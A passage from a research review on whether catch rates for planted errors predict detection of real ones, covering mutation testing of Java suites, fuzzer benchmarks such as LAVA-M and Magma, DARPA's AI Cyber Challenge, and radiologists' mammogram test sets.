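Most of these bugs are mistakes about what the program should do, or about facts outside the line in question. They resemble research flaws that a reader can detect only by knowing a theorem's conditions. Among the bugs with no matching mutant, the correlation between mutation score and detection was negligible or negative.

### Do suites with higher scores catch more bugs?

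Just and colleagues tested whether suites that catch more artificial changes are also more likely to catch real bugs. They used three tools to generate 35,141 test suites, about a fifth of which caught the bug they were paired with. For 194 bugs, some suites caught the bug and others missed it. For those bugs, the correlation between mutation score (the share of artificial changes a suite catches) and catching the bug was usually moderate or strong. It was significantly stronger than the correlation for coverage in four of the five programs.

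They then removed the effect of coverage by comparing suites in pairs and counting only mutants in code that both suites ran. For 182 of the 194 bugs, the suites that caught the bug still had significantly higher scores. The probability that a suite that caught the bug scored higher than one that missed it was 66% to 81%, depending on the program, where 50% would mean no relationship. This is fairly good evidence that mutant scores can help predict which suites are better at catching real bugs, but any single comparison could easily be wrong.

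The tool placed mutants only in the classes (units of Java code) that the bug fix had changed, which helped because mutants elsewhere would have obscured the difference. A tester who plants errors in new work can't target them this way, because the tester doesn't know where the natural errors are.

### The dispute over suite size

Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) objected in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* that the earlier study had not held the number of tests constant. Test suite size is therefore a possible confounder, as time was for the reviewers in the previous section.

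They used 231 of the same Java bugs and 68 bugs from four C programs. For each bug, they pooled all the available tests and drew 10,000 random suites of varying size, then 10,000 at each of 20 fixed sizes. When suite size varied, most correlations between mutation score and catching the bug were between 0.35 and 0.75. At a fixed size, they fell to roughly 0.05 to 0.20.

Mutation scores were still useful in the same data. At each suite size, Papadakis and colleagues compared the top-scoring 10% of suites to randomly chosen ones. For 138 of the Java bugs and 59 of the C bugs, the top suites were significantly more likely to catch the bug, by an average of 11 percentage points in Java and 46 in C. There was no significant gain for the remaining 40% of Java bugs and 13% of C bugs.

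They traced the weak correlations to irrelevant mutants. For half the bugs, at least one mutant failed nearly the same tests as the bug. But only about 1% of all mutants behaved even moderately like the bug under study. The mutation score weights all mutants equally, so the few informative ones hardly affect it.

Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) replied in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*. The group included Just and several others from the 2014 study. Their main statistical point is that the correlations at fixed size could not have been high. Catching one particular bug is a yes-or-no outcome, and the correlation between such an outcome and a normally distributed score has an upper limit:

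r_max = exp(−z² / 2) / √(2π × p × (1 − p))

Here p is the share of suites that catch the bug, and z is the point on the standard normal curve with a share p of the area to its right. The limit is about 0.8 if half the suites catch the bug, 0.58 if 90% or 10% do, and about 0.27 if 99% do. It falls toward the extremes because of the same ceiling effect and the corresponding floor effect at zero.

Four of the bugs illustrate how much this matters:

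| Bug | Tests in the pool that expose it | Correlation at fixed sizes (5% to 20% of the pool) | Correlation when size varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart-24 | 1,998 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Math-6 | 152 | 0.00 to 0.01 | 0.42 |
| Closure-100 | 23 | 0.12 to 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Lang-51 | 1 | 0.57 to 0.70 | 0.39 |

Because 1,998 tests expose Chart-24, practically every suite caught it, which left almost no variation in detection to correlate. Only one test exposes Lang-51, and for that bug the correlation was higher when suite size was fixed than when it varied. If suite size explained the correlation, fixing it should have lowered the correlation for this bug too.

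Chen and colleagues also dispute that suite size is a confounder at all. Programmers write tests to exercise the program's features, and the number of tests follows from that. They can also merge ten tests into one without changing what the suite catches. On this view, holding size constant removes part of what makes a suite good.

The reply shows that figures of 0.05 to 0.20 can't be taken as the true strength of the link, but it doesn't show that the link is strong, because a low limit is compatible with either a weak link or a strong one. So Chen and colleagues ran a different comparison on the 231 Java bugs, using only tests that developers had written. They built up suites test by test, adding a test only if it caught a new mutant, and compared them with random suites of the same size. The suites built with mutants were more likely to catch the bug. Suites built to increase coverage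 did as well or better at first, but coverage soon reached its maximum, and after that choosing tests by mutants worked better.

They also shrank suites that caught the bug by removing tests that weren't needed to maintain the mutation score. Most of these smaller suites still caught the bug, whereas suites shrunk using coverage lost much of their ability to do so. This is more encouraging than the result from the pairs of suites in the 2014 study, where a quarter of the losses in bug detection did not change the mutation score. The two results are consistent if developers' suites often contain other tests that catch the same bug, because losing one test would then do less harm than in a pair built around a single exposing test.

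Among test suites of the same size, the link between catching mutants and catching real bugs appears to be modest, except among the top scorers. This is the link that matters when choosing between two suites of 500 tests. An audit meant to detect less thorough testing can let suite size vary, just as an audit of reviewers could let their time vary. Removing tests from a suite can't increase the number of mutants or bugs it catches, so the two catch rates can't move in opposite directions, though one may fall while the other stays the same. Paper reviewers' catch rates on easy and hard errors could move in opposite directions, because reviewers can shift their attention.

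### Easy, redundant and hard mutants

The delivery program shows why a mutation score can overstate how good a test suite is. Every possible order exposes mutant B, so any test catches it. Researchers call such mutants trivial. Mutants A and C are duplicates, since "more than 50" and "51 or more" mean the same for whole numbers. The only test that catches A, an order of exactly 50, also catches B and E, so B and E are redundant once A is included.

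A mutant subsumes another if every test that catches the first also catches the second. Removing the duplicates and the subsumed mutants leaves only A and D. A suite with a single test, the order of 80, catches B and E, so it scores 40% on the full list but 0% on the short one. The remaining mutants, called subsuming mutants, tend to be harder to catch, though not all are, since any order below 50 catches D.

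*Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (Luo, Moran and colleagues, 2018) compared both kinds of list with the 357 Java bugs. Of about 246,000 mutants that the tests could catch, 22,000 were subsuming. The study evaluated eight methods for deciding which tests to run first. It scored each method from 0 to 1 by how early the tests caught the errors, so it measured speed rather than catch rates. The methods averaged 0.63 on real bugs, 0.81 on all mutants and 0.60 on subsuming mutants, so removing the easy and redundant mutants turned a large overestimate into a small underestimate.

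Using only the harder, subsuming mutants did little to improve the ranking of the methods. Luo and colleagues measured agreement between rankings on a scale from −1 to 1. The ranking on real bugs had an agreement of 0.14 with the ranking on all mutants and −0.07 with the ranking on subsuming mutants. The method that ranked first on both sets of mutants ranked last on real bugs. With a score that also took running time into account, agreement was much better, at 0.57 for all mutants and 0.64 for subsuming ones, but using the harder set again made little difference. The study compared only eight methods, and most of the differences between them on real bugs were too small to be significant on the score that ignored running time, so noise may explain some of the disagreement. The study suggests that harder planted errors can bring scores closer to their level on real bugs without improving the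 ranking.

Difficulty is also different from resemblance. Gay and Salahirad looked for resemblance in 144 of the Java bugs. To make it as likely as possible, they placed mutants on the lines that developers had changed to fix each bug. They counted a mutant as strongly coupled to a bug if exactly the same tests failed on both, for the same reasons. Of 32,002 mutants, 9.9% met this standard, and 74 of the 144 bugs (51%) had at least one such mutant. This share is lower than the 2014 study's 73% mainly because the standard is stricter. The 2014 study required only that a test exposing the bug catch one additional mutant. The share of bugs with a strongly coupled mutant ranged from 27% in a compiler to 60% in a mathematics library.

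Some kinds of change were much better stand-ins for real bugs than others. Gay and Salahirad estimate that dropping the poor stand-ins would cut the number of mutants by 81% and still leave a varied set. About a quarter of the remaining mutants would be strongly coupled to a bug. They did not test whether scores on this smaller set better predict how well tests detect new bugs.

Language models could make mutants that fixed rules can't. Just and colleagues judged it unmanageable to replace every method call with every alternative, but a model that reads the surrounding code could pick out the two or three methods a programmer might plausibly confuse. It could also write subtly wrong algorithms, which are the largest group of real bugs without a matching mutant. Mutants that look like programmers' mistakes are not necessarily better predictors, so researchers would have to check whether the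 test suites that catch them also catch real bugs. They would need bugs from after the model's training, because the Java bugs in these studies and their fixes have been public for years, and a model could reproduce them from memory.

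## Do security tools that find planted vulnerabilities find real ones?

A fuzzer is a security tool that makes up its own tests. It starts with a few valid inputs, such as image files, alters them at random, runs the program on huge numbers of the altered versions, and records every input that makes the program crash or hang. Many fuzzers also keep the inputs that make the program run code that earlier inputs didn't reach, and alter those further. Some of the crashes come from vulnerabilities, which are bugs that an attacker could use.

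The threshold matters less here than with human reviewers, because each report comes with an input that makes the program fail. Counting bugs is harder, since one bug may cause thousands of crashing inputs. Planted bugs solve this problem because the tester knows how to recognise each one.

### How LAVA plants bugs

LAVA, a tool from 2016, plants bugs automatically. It runs a program on a valid input and tracks how the program uses each byte. It looks for bytes that the program reads but hardly uses, such as an ignored field at the start of a file. At a point the program reaches later in the same run, LAVA adds code that corrupts the program's memory if those bytes equal a certain number. All other inputs work as before. The number usually has 32 bits, so a random guess has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of matching.

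LAVA's makers used it to create LAVA-M, a set of four small Unix programs that became a popular test for fuzzers. According to *Magma* (2020), the set averages 566 planted bugs per program, all of a single type. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) warned that such bugs may not resemble those in ordinary software, and noted that fairly simple techniques could find all the planted ones.

One such technique is to give the fuzzer a dictionary, a list of constants taken from the compiled program. The list includes the numbers that trigger the planted bugs, so the fuzzer no longer has to guess them. In one comparison in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (Bundt, Fasano and colleagues, 2021), the widely used fuzzer AFL found 15 of 861 planted bugs (2%) without a dictionary and 655 (76%) with one.

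The dictionary would probably help much less with natural bugs. *An Empirical Study on Benchmarks of Artificial Software Vulnerabilities* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2020) compared the values that an input must match to reach and trigger 2,669 artificial bugs and 80 natural vulnerabilities. In LAVA-M, 92% of these values were 32-bit integers, compared with 17% for the natural vulnerabilities, where single characters were most common. Programs with natural vulnerabilities also often transformed the input before comparing it, such as by converting text to a number, while LAVA usually compares the bytes directly. Bugs that security experts had written by hand for an earlier contest were closer to the natural ones in both respects.

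### Eighty-three years of processor time

Bundt and colleagues set out to test whether results on planted bugs carry over to natural ones. They ran eight fuzzers on 20 programs with planted bugs. Four were the LAVA-M programs, and 16 came from Rode0day, a bug-finding contest whose organisers mostly planted the bugs with newer versions of LAVA. Most experiments ran for 24 hours, but one ran for 7 days and another for 28. The experiments used more than 83 years of processor time in total.

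The newer bugs were harder to find, though not by much:

| Bugs | Median time to find one |
|---|---|
| LAVA-M, easier programs | 1 minute |
| Rode0day, easier programs | 4 minutes |
| Rode0day, harder programs | about 3 hours |
| Known natural bugs | none found |

Some of the newer bugs depend on a calculation with three values from the input. For example, the product of two values minus a third must equal a certain number. Several fuzzers avoided the extra difficulty of this calculation by setting the first two values to zero, which leaves only a single number to match. Difficulty also depended on the fuzzer. Angora took a median of about 100 seconds to find one bug of this type, while QSYM took over two hours and AFL took about three days.

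The same programs contained at least 50 natural bugs that other people had already reported, and no fuzzer found any of them. This reflects the set-up of the experiment as well as the difficulty of the bugs. The known bugs in tcpdump, a program that analyses network traffic, need command-line options that the experiment did not use, so no input could have triggered them. Detecting most of the bugs also requires a memory checker, which catches memory errors that would not otherwise crash the program, and the team ran the fuzzers without one. In a later experiment, improved versions of two of the fuzzers occasionally found three of the four known bugs in `file`, a program that identifies file types.

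### The main path

Bundt and colleagues offer an explanation for the remaining gap. They define a program's main path as the parts that fuzzers typically reach within an hour. In the three programs with known natural bugs, they counted the steps between the main path and each planted bug, where a step is a jump from one block of code to the next. Of the 204 planted bugs, 172 were at most one step from the main path.

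LAVA can plant a bug only in code that one of its inputs has run, and those inputs mostly follow common paths through the program. The fuzzer starts from similar inputs, so it soon runs the code next to the bug and only has to find the value that triggers it.

Natural bugs can be anywhere in a program, including code that fuzzers don't reach. A fuzzer would have had to pass through at least two functions off the main path to trigger the two bugs in `file` that needed no memory checker to detect. In the database program SQLite, 34% of the code blocks that run when known bugs are triggered were not reached by any fuzzer in any experiment. Finding new code gets exponentially harder as a fuzzer moves further from the code it has already covered, so even a modest extra distance can make a bug much harder to reach. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison of distances uses only two natural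 bugs.

Earlier searches had also missed those bugs. Google's free fuzzing service had been running on `file` for years, and the developers of `file` had presumably fixed the bugs it found easily. The natural bugs left in a heavily tested program are therefore hard for the tools that have already searched it, but a program nobody has fuzzed may have many easy ones. *SoK: Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing* (2024) examined the natural bugs that researchers cite as proof that their fuzzers work. In 14 cases, the bugs were in projects that their developers had abandoned years earlier or that hardly anyone used.

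### Does the ranking carry over?

The experiment can't show whether fuzzers' ranking on planted bugs predicts their ranking on natural ones, because none of the eight fuzzers found any natural bugs. Even on planted bugs, the ranking changed from program to program. QSYM, which calculates the values needed to get past a condition, found the most bugs in 10 of the 16 contest programs. Four other fuzzers shared first place in the remaining six.

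Other studies offer only limited evidence. Geng and colleagues cite an experiment in which Angora found almost all the LAVA bugs and AFL found fewer, but AFL did better on some natural vulnerabilities over eight 24-hour runs. This reverses the ranking, but only for a few chosen examples. *UNIFUZZ* (2020), which compared fuzzers on real programs, found that QSYM discovered the most bugs in tcpdump. Bundt and colleagues tested fuzzers on planted bugs, and Angora came first in tcpdump, although QSYM led overall. The two studies differed in more than the bugs, so comparing them gives weak evidence either way.

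### Putting real bugs back

The Magma benchmark puts real bugs back into programs. Its makers take a vulnerability that developers have fixed, undo the fix in a current version of the program, and add a few lines that record when a fuzzer runs the faulty code and when it triggers the bug. As with LAVA, the tester has a known list of bugs, but the bugs in Magma are mistakes that programmers originally made by accident.

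In *The Impact of Magma*, Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested three fuzzers for 24 hours on the latest version of Magma, which has 127 bugs in nine programs. AFL++, a successor to AFL, triggered 40 (31%), Honggfuzz 28 (22%) and libFuzzer 10 (8%). Together they triggered 43, so the two weaker fuzzers found at most three bugs that AFL++ missed. This is roughly what the model with one skill predicts, in which a better checker catches nearly everything a weaker one does, and more.

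The fuzzers reached the faulty code of 77 bugs but triggered only 43 of them. For the other 34, a fuzzer ran the faulty code without putting the program into the state in which it fails, so distance from the main path can explain only some of the misses. A reviewer can similarly read a sentence that contains an error without noticing it.

A fuzzer's score on Magma should be a better guide to how well it finds natural bugs than its score on LAVA-M, but Magma has its own biases. Like other collections of natural errors, it contains only bugs that somebody had already found, many of them probably with tools much like those being tested. No result here shows whether fuzzers that do better on Magma find more new vulnerabilities.

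### Fuzzing thousands of mutants

In *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis*, Görz, Mathis and colleagues (2023) used mutations instead, testing AFL, AFL++, libFuzzer and Honggfuzz on 141,278 of them in seven programs. To reduce the computation needed, they grouped mutations that were unlikely to interfere with one another and tested them together.

AFL++ did best but detected only 8.8% of the mutations. It ran the changed code for 31% of them and detected 28% of those. Most of the rest would not have made the program crash. For example, a mutation may make the program calculate a wrong total and otherwise run normally. A test suite can compare the total with the right answer, but a fuzzer has no right answer to compare it with. Adding a memory checker raised the catch rate only to 9.1%.

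Planted errors can therefore be much harder or much easier for a fuzzer to catch than natural ones. With a dictionary, AFL caught 76% of LAVA bugs, while its successor caught 31% of the bugs in Magma and under 9% of mutations. *In the Magma chamber* (2025) reports that five fuzzers triggered 8% of the bugs planted by FixReverter, a tool that undoes code resembling past fixes. These figures come from different programs, but they vary so widely that a tester can't predict the catch rate on natural bugs from the rate on planted ones without calibrating the particular method of planting.

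Görz and colleagues also report that 71 of 100 recent vulnerabilities were coupled to one of their kinds of mutation. They judged this from the form of the code, so it shows only that the vulnerabilities resemble the mutations. Among the three fuzzers that both studies tested, AFL++ came first on mutants and on Magma's real bugs, which is weak evidence that rank on mutants predicts rank on real bugs. With three fuzzers, the same one would come first on both a third of the time by chance.

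### Tools that read code

Other tools look for vulnerabilities by reading the code. Their makers have often tested them on artificial suites such as Juliet, a US government collection of tens of thousands of short programs, each written to show one type of flaw. In programs this short, the flaw cannot be far from the main path, and everything needed to recognise it is nearby.

For detectors that learn from examples, scores on artificial flaws poorly predicted performance on real ones. In 2020, Saikat Chakraborty and colleagues tested several such detectors on code from the Chromium browser and the Linux kernel, and found that performance fell by more than half. Some of the detectors had learned from largely artificial examples, so performance fell partly because the real flaws were harder and partly because the detectors relied on patterns that worked only on the artificial ones. Language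 models have since replaced these detectors because they can follow code across a large project and write inputs to test whether a suspected flaw is real.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested this newer kind of system in its AI Cyber Challenge. In the 2025 final, systems from seven teams worked for about 143 hours without human help, searching open-source C and Java projects for vulnerabilities and trying to fix them. Most of the systems combined fuzzers with language models. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the results in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*.

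The scored part of the final contained 63 planted vulnerabilities. Experts wrote most of them by hand, modelled on past ones, so that language models could not have memorised the answers. The vulnerabilities varied widely in difficulty. Ordinary fuzzing on many processors can find about half, and the organisers included some easy ones to test how well the systems repaired them.

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities (86%). They also found vulnerabilities that the organisers had not planted. DARPA first counted 18 of these, and Zhang and colleagues later listed 25 across 10 projects.

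The systems that caught 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities (86%) also found 25 natural ones, but 86% is a poor estimate of the share of natural ones they caught. Mills's formula would put the natural total at 25 × 63 / 54, or about 29, which would leave an implausibly low four undiscovered in 24 large projects. When Hazimeh and colleagues updated Magma, they found 246 vulnerabilities that had been reported in its nine programs since the 2021 version. Some of those were of kinds that the contest's systems did not look for, but the systems almost certainly caught far less than 86% of the natural vulnerabilities.

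One reason was that the systems often had a rough location for the planted vulnerability. In 32 of the 48 scored projects, they had to examine a recent change to the code. Changes with a planted vulnerability were between 163 and 1,407 lines long, while those without one ran from 3,200 lines to over a million. Of the 22 planted vulnerabilities that the systems found and ordinary fuzzing could not, 15 were in these recent changes. The systems would seldom have a rough location for a natural bug in old code.

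### Did the best teams on planted bugs find the most natural ones?

The public data allow only a partial comparison. In the table below, the discovery scores come from Zhang and colleagues and reflect speed as well as the number of vulnerabilities found. The information on natural finds comes from DARPA, from programme manager Andrew Carney's slides, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, and from the fourth-placed team's own report, *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Woodcock and colleagues, 2025).

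| Team | Discovery score | Natural vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.6 | most of any team |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.1 | at least one |
| Theori | 54.3 | most in Java |
| Trail of Bits | 52.4 | at least one |
| All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain | 52.3 | six |
| Shellphish | 47.8 | at least one |
| Lacrosse | 1.5 | at least one |

Team Atlanta came first on both measures. Theori found the most natural vulnerabilities in Java and also had the highest discovery score for Java, 31.6 points to the runner-up's 29.7. These results seem to support the idea that a team's rank on one measure predicts its rank on the other, at least at the top.

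But the two measures overlap, because natural vulnerabilities could also earn points, according to *PatchIsland* (2026). Demonstrating a planted vulnerability earned a team one or two points, depending on how quickly it submitted. If natural ones counted the same, they would have added at least six points to Team Atlanta's score, since it found at least as many as the six reported by the team All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain. Team Atlanta led 42-b3yond-6ug by 9.5 points, so it might not have come first on planted vulnerabilities alone. Theori's lead in Java was less than two points, which a single natural find could account for.

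System failures also affected the scores. Trail of Bits and Theori scored well early and then stalled, probably because a very large project filled their disks, and Lacrosse's system ran out of memory and stopped. Nearly all the natural finds came from projects released in the second of the contest's seven phases, before most of these failures. Many of the easier planted vulnerabilities came later, when a stalled system could not find them. Whether a team's system kept running therefore strongly affected its score on planted vulnerabilities but had much less effect on its natural finds.

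The natural vulnerabilities that the systems found may also have been fairly easy. Other teams also found four of the six that the fourth-placed team found, according to FuzzingBrain's *Our Key Achievements*. Nobody knows which natural vulnerabilities all seven systems missed, so the contest can't show whether scores on planted vulnerabilities predict performance on the missed ones.

### When an easy bug is hard for a stronger system

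The contest also produced exceptions to the floor inference. Some planted vulnerabilities that ordinary fuzzing can find were missed by most or all of the contest's far more capable systems. Zhang and colleagues attribute these misses to mundane obstacles. One bug appears only when the program runs on the same input twice, so systems that checked their finding with a single run discarded it. In another project, five bugs of the same type were in one large function, and several systems discarded some of them as duplicates. Team Atlanta's system won the contest even though it silently failed on one project's Java challenges.

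A later system shows the same pattern more clearly. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) tests a new version of the fourth-placed system on 40 of the contest's planted vulnerabilities. The new version found 36 and the old one 14, while Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, found 26. Team Atlanta found 29 of them in the contest. The new version found nine of the 12 vulnerabilities that most teams had missed (75%) and 27 of the other 28 (96%). The vulnerabilities that were hard for the 2025 systems were thus still harder than average for a much stronger one, although its developers had the advantage of knowing the contest and its results.

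The developers attribute the four remaining misses to complex vulnerabilities that need deeper analysis. Yet Zhang and colleagues list three of the four, including the bug that needs two runs, as ones that ordinary fuzzing can find. When a system like this misses an easy bug, the cause may be a broken or badly configured part rather than poor reasoning. Such misses are still useful to know about, because a broken part can also make the system miss hard bugs.

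### From the semifinal to the final

In the contest's 2024 semifinal, the systems found 22 planted vulnerabilities, or 37%, and DARPA (2024) reported one natural bug, in SQLite. A year later, the systems found 86% of the planted vulnerabilities and at least 18 natural bugs. Both numbers rose, as we would expect if planted catch rates track real finds over time, but this is only one rough comparison.

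Two rounds are very little evidence, and much else changed between them. The final covered more projects, only the seven best teams took part, and each had $50,000 to spend on language models, far more than in the semifinal. Better systems and bigger budgets would raise both numbers, so the fact that both rose doesn't help rank teams with equal budgets, though it is mildly encouraging for an audit meant to detect a loss of resources. No study here has weakened a security tool in steps and recorded its catch rates on planted and natural vulnerabilities.

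## Does a radiologist's score on a test set predict the cancers caught in practice?

In breast screening, women who have no symptoms have X-rays (mammograms) to check for cancer. Radiologists and other specialists, called readers, interpret the mammograms and decide which women to recall for further tests. About 7 to 15 in every 1,000 women screened have cancer. A reader's catch rate is the share of women with cancer whom the reader recalls, and a false alarm is the recall of a woman without cancer.

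Several countries also check their readers with test sets, which are collections of old mammograms with known outcomes. The sets in the studies below contain between 60 and about 200 cases. Up to about 35% of the cases in a set show cancer, a far higher share than in ordinary screening.

The cancers in these mammogram tests are real, like the programmers' mistakes in the Magma benchmark, so the studies can't show whether artificial errors behave like natural ones. But they can show whether a radiologist's score on known cases predicts the cancers caught in ordinary work, and whether harder cases improve the prediction.

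### Counting the cancers that readers miss

Researchers have to wait to find out which cancers a reader missed in practice. Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017), in *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set and Performance in Clinical Practice*, counted a cancer as missed if the reader did not recall the woman and she was diagnosed within 12 months. This rule wrongly counts a fast-growing tumour that was invisible on the mammogram as a miss, and it leaves out a slow-growing one that the reader overlooked if it is diagnosed two years later.

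England has a quicker way to count missed cancers because two readers examine every mammogram. If the first reader passes a woman as normal and the second finds a cancer, that counts as a miss for the first reader. But this method doesn't count cancers that both readers miss, which are probably the hardest to find.

With either method, each reader sees few cancers. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013) point out in *Screening Mammography* that it can take years to collect enough data to judge whether a reader meets national standards, and years more to see whether training has helped. In *Methods for Evaluating Mammography Imaging Techniques*, Rutter (2000) describes a study she did with Stephen Taplin of 27 readers at an American health organisation. The mammograms each reader screened over several years included an average of 15 cancers. One reader had only one cancer to find and caught it, for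 a catch rate of 100%.

Test sets are attractive because a radiologist can see as many cancers in an afternoon or two as in years of screening, and every radiologist sees the same ones.

### Five test sets

Miglioretti and colleagues are the only researchers here who varied the difficulty of the test. They recruited 83 radiologists through the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a group of US registries that link mammograms to later cancer diagnoses. They randomly assigned each radiologist to one of four test sets, each with 109 cases. Two years later, 48 of the radiologists took a fifth set of 110 cases.

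Three experts had graded each cancer as obvious, intermediate or subtle. Sets 1, 2 and 5 had 15 cancers each, and sets 3 and 4 had 30. Subtle cancers made up 13% of the cancers in sets 1 and 3, and 33% of those in the other sets.

The researchers scored the tests by the catch rate on cancers only and by expert recall, which also includes the 14 to 21 healthy women in each set whose mammograms looked suspicious enough for the experts to recall them. For each set, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between readers' test scores and their catch rates in practice. A correlation of 1 means that readers rank in the same order on both.

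| Set | Obvious / intermediate / subtle cancers | Average catch rate on cancers | Readers in the correlation | Correlation, cancers only | Correlation, expert recall (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 / 8 / 2 | 83% | 16 | −0.11 | 0.07 (−0.44 to 0.54) |
| 2 | 3 / 7 / 5 | 75% | 16 | 0.19 | 0.35 (−0.17 to 0.72) |
| 3 | 10 / 16 / 4 | 74% | 11 | 0.38 | −0.10 (−0.66 to 0.53) |
| 4 | 6 / 14 / 10 | 72% | 15 | −0.51 | −0.51 (−0.81 to 0.00) |
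| 5 | 3 / 7 / 5 | 74% | 20 | 0.44 | 0.44 (0.00 to 0.74) |

Because the intervals are wide, the researchers also combined similar sets. For sets 2 and 5, which had few but harder cancers, the correlation was 0.46 on expert recall (95% interval 0.16 to 0.69) and 0.37 on cancers only (0.04 to 0.62). For sets 3 and 4, with 30 cancers, it was −0.28 on expert recall and −0.13 on cancers only, neither significantly different from zero. Across all five sets, the correlation was 0.15 (−0.08 to 0.36). Miglioretti and colleagues conclude that a test set reflects practice better when cancers are few and hard to detect.

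### Was it difficulty or frequency?

The design should in principle separate difficulty from frequency, because it includes easier and harder sets at each frequency. But the results for difficulty conflict. Among the sets with 15 cancers, the harder ones predicted practice better than the easier one (0.35 and 0.44 against 0.07, on expert recall). Among the sets with 30 cancers, the harder one predicted it worse (−0.51 against −0.10). With so few readers, chance could easily explain both differences.

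The evidence on frequency is somewhat firmer. When readers were scored on expert recall, the combined correlation was 0.33 for sets with 15 cancers and −0.28 for sets with 30, a difference that chance would rarely produce. When they were scored on cancers only, the correlations were 0.21 and −0.13, a difference that chance could explain. A truly negative correlation would also mean that readers who did better on the test tended to do worse in practice, which is hard to believe.

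Another reason for caution about frequency is that the result is unexpected. A test with 30 cancers measures a reader's catch rate more precisely than a test with 15, so it should have predicted practice better, but the test with fewer cancers did. Miglioretti and colleagues say this advantage is hard to explain. Perhaps readers behave more as they do in the clinic when a test has fewer cancers, since the rarity of a target affects how people search for it.

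Set 5 differed from the other sets in more than difficulty. Readers took it two years later, some after a training course, and the researchers compared their scores with one year of practice instead of three. Some readers took both set 2 and set 5, so they may count twice in the figure of 0.46.

The sets differed little in difficulty, too. Set 2 had only three more subtle cancers than set 1, and the first four sets had 91 of their 109 cases in common. The experts' difficulty labels also matched the catch rates poorly. Readers caught 74% of the cancers in set 3, which the experts considered easier, and 75% in set 2, which they considered harder. By catch rate, only set 1 was noticeably easier, and its readers still missed one cancer in six.

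So the study can't show what happens with a test of cancers so easy that nearly everyone scores 95% or more. The two easier sets combined had a correlation of −0.04 with practice (−0.41 to 0.35), which doesn't support ranking readers by their scores on easier cases. Miglioretti and colleagues find it reasonable that obvious cancers would not help to tell readers apart. This ceiling effect is a good argument for harder tests, but the experiment is too small to confirm it.

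### The same mammograms in the clinic

Test scores were better at predicting the average catch rate in practice, at least for the same cancers. The mammograms in the test sets came from real screening, so Miglioretti and colleagues could look up what the original readers had decided. Readers caught between 72% and 83% of the cancers on the test, depending on the set, while the original readers had caught between 73% and 83% of the same cancers in the clinic. The intervals are wide, but there is no sign that taking a test changed the average catch rate much.

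However, the readers in the study caught 87% of cancers on average across all their screening work. The test cancers were harder than the usual mix, so the test score underestimated the everyday catch rate. Mills's estimate goes wrong in the opposite direction when the planted errors are too easy.

Soh and colleagues compared test and clinic more directly in 2013. They gave ten experienced Australian readers about 200 mammograms each that the reader had already judged in the clinic, sometimes years before. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between a reader's old and new judgments was 0.72 to 0.73 when earlier images of the same women were available. Five other readers who read one set twice under the same test conditions reached 0.77. Readers' test judgments therefore matched their clinical judgments almost as closely as judgments from two sittings of the same test matched each other.

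The readers also tended to catch more cancers in the test than they had in the clinic, although the difference was not significant. This could be because the researchers aimed for equal numbers of cancers that the reader had caught and missed, which puts the clinical catch rate in these cases at 50%. A reader who normally catches far more than half will tend to score higher on the test, with no change in skill or effort.

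Both studies suggest that test results reflect clinical reading fairly well when the cases are the same. When a test score predicts practice poorly, the more likely reasons are that the cases differ and that each reader has seen too few cancers.

### How high could the correlation have been?

Chance shrinks a correlation when each score depends on few cases, as it did with the invented reviewers earlier. The readers in the 2017 study had seen an average of 26 cancers in the three years before the first test. A reader who catches 87% in the long run could easily score from 75% to 100% on 26 cancers. The score on a test with 15 cancers is even less certain.

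Suppose readers' long-run catch rates have a standard deviation of 6 percentage points in practice and 10 on a test with 15 cancers. Chance then adds scatter of about 7 points in practice and 11 on the test, so both scores have a reliability of about 0.45. Even if the test ranked readers perfectly by their long-run ability in practice, the expected correlation between the two scores would be only about 0.45. The observed correlation of 0.37 for sets 2 and 5 could therefore reflect a strong link, but its interval starts at 0.04, so the link could also be very weak.

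Other small studies have the same difficulty, and they disagree about which part of the score carries over to practice:

- Soh, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Certain performance values arising from mammographic test set readings correlate well with clinical audit*, tested 20 radiologists on 60 cases, 20 of them with cancer. The share of cancers that readers located on the test had a correlation of 0.57 with their catch rate in practice. With 20 readers, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.8. The researchers advise caution in applying the test's results on false alarms to the clinic.
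- Scott, Evans and colleagues (2009), in *The relationship between real life breast screening and an annual self assessment scheme*, compared test results and practice for about 40 readers in one UK region. Miglioretti and colleagues put the significant correlations at 0.29 to 0.41. They included the rate of missed cancers but not the share of cases correctly recalled.
- Rutter and Taplin tested their 27 readers on 113 cases, 30 with cancer. The correlation between catch rates on the test and in practice was −0.10. For the share of healthy women whom readers correctly did not recall, it was 0.45.

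Rutter and Taplin also separately estimated each reader's threshold for recalling women and ability to tell cancer from healthy tissue. The estimated correlation between test and practice was 0.21 for the threshold and −0.03 for ability, so if either carried over, it was the threshold. Both intervals include zero, though, and the one for ability runs from −0.48 to 0.45.

The test in that study was hard, since the original readers had missed a third of its cancers. The readers who took the test all worked for the same organisation, and many discussed difficult cases with one another every day, so there may have been little difference in skill for the test to measure.

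### A test that works as an alarm

The UK has used a testing scheme called PERFORMS for more than 30 years. Readers in the national screening programme regularly take sets of 60 challenging cases, about a third of them with cancer. The scheme flags a reader as an outlier if their score falls below the 25th percentile of their colleagues' scores by more than 1.5 times the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Organisers then notify the reader and the regional quality office, which may review the reader's practice or arrange training.

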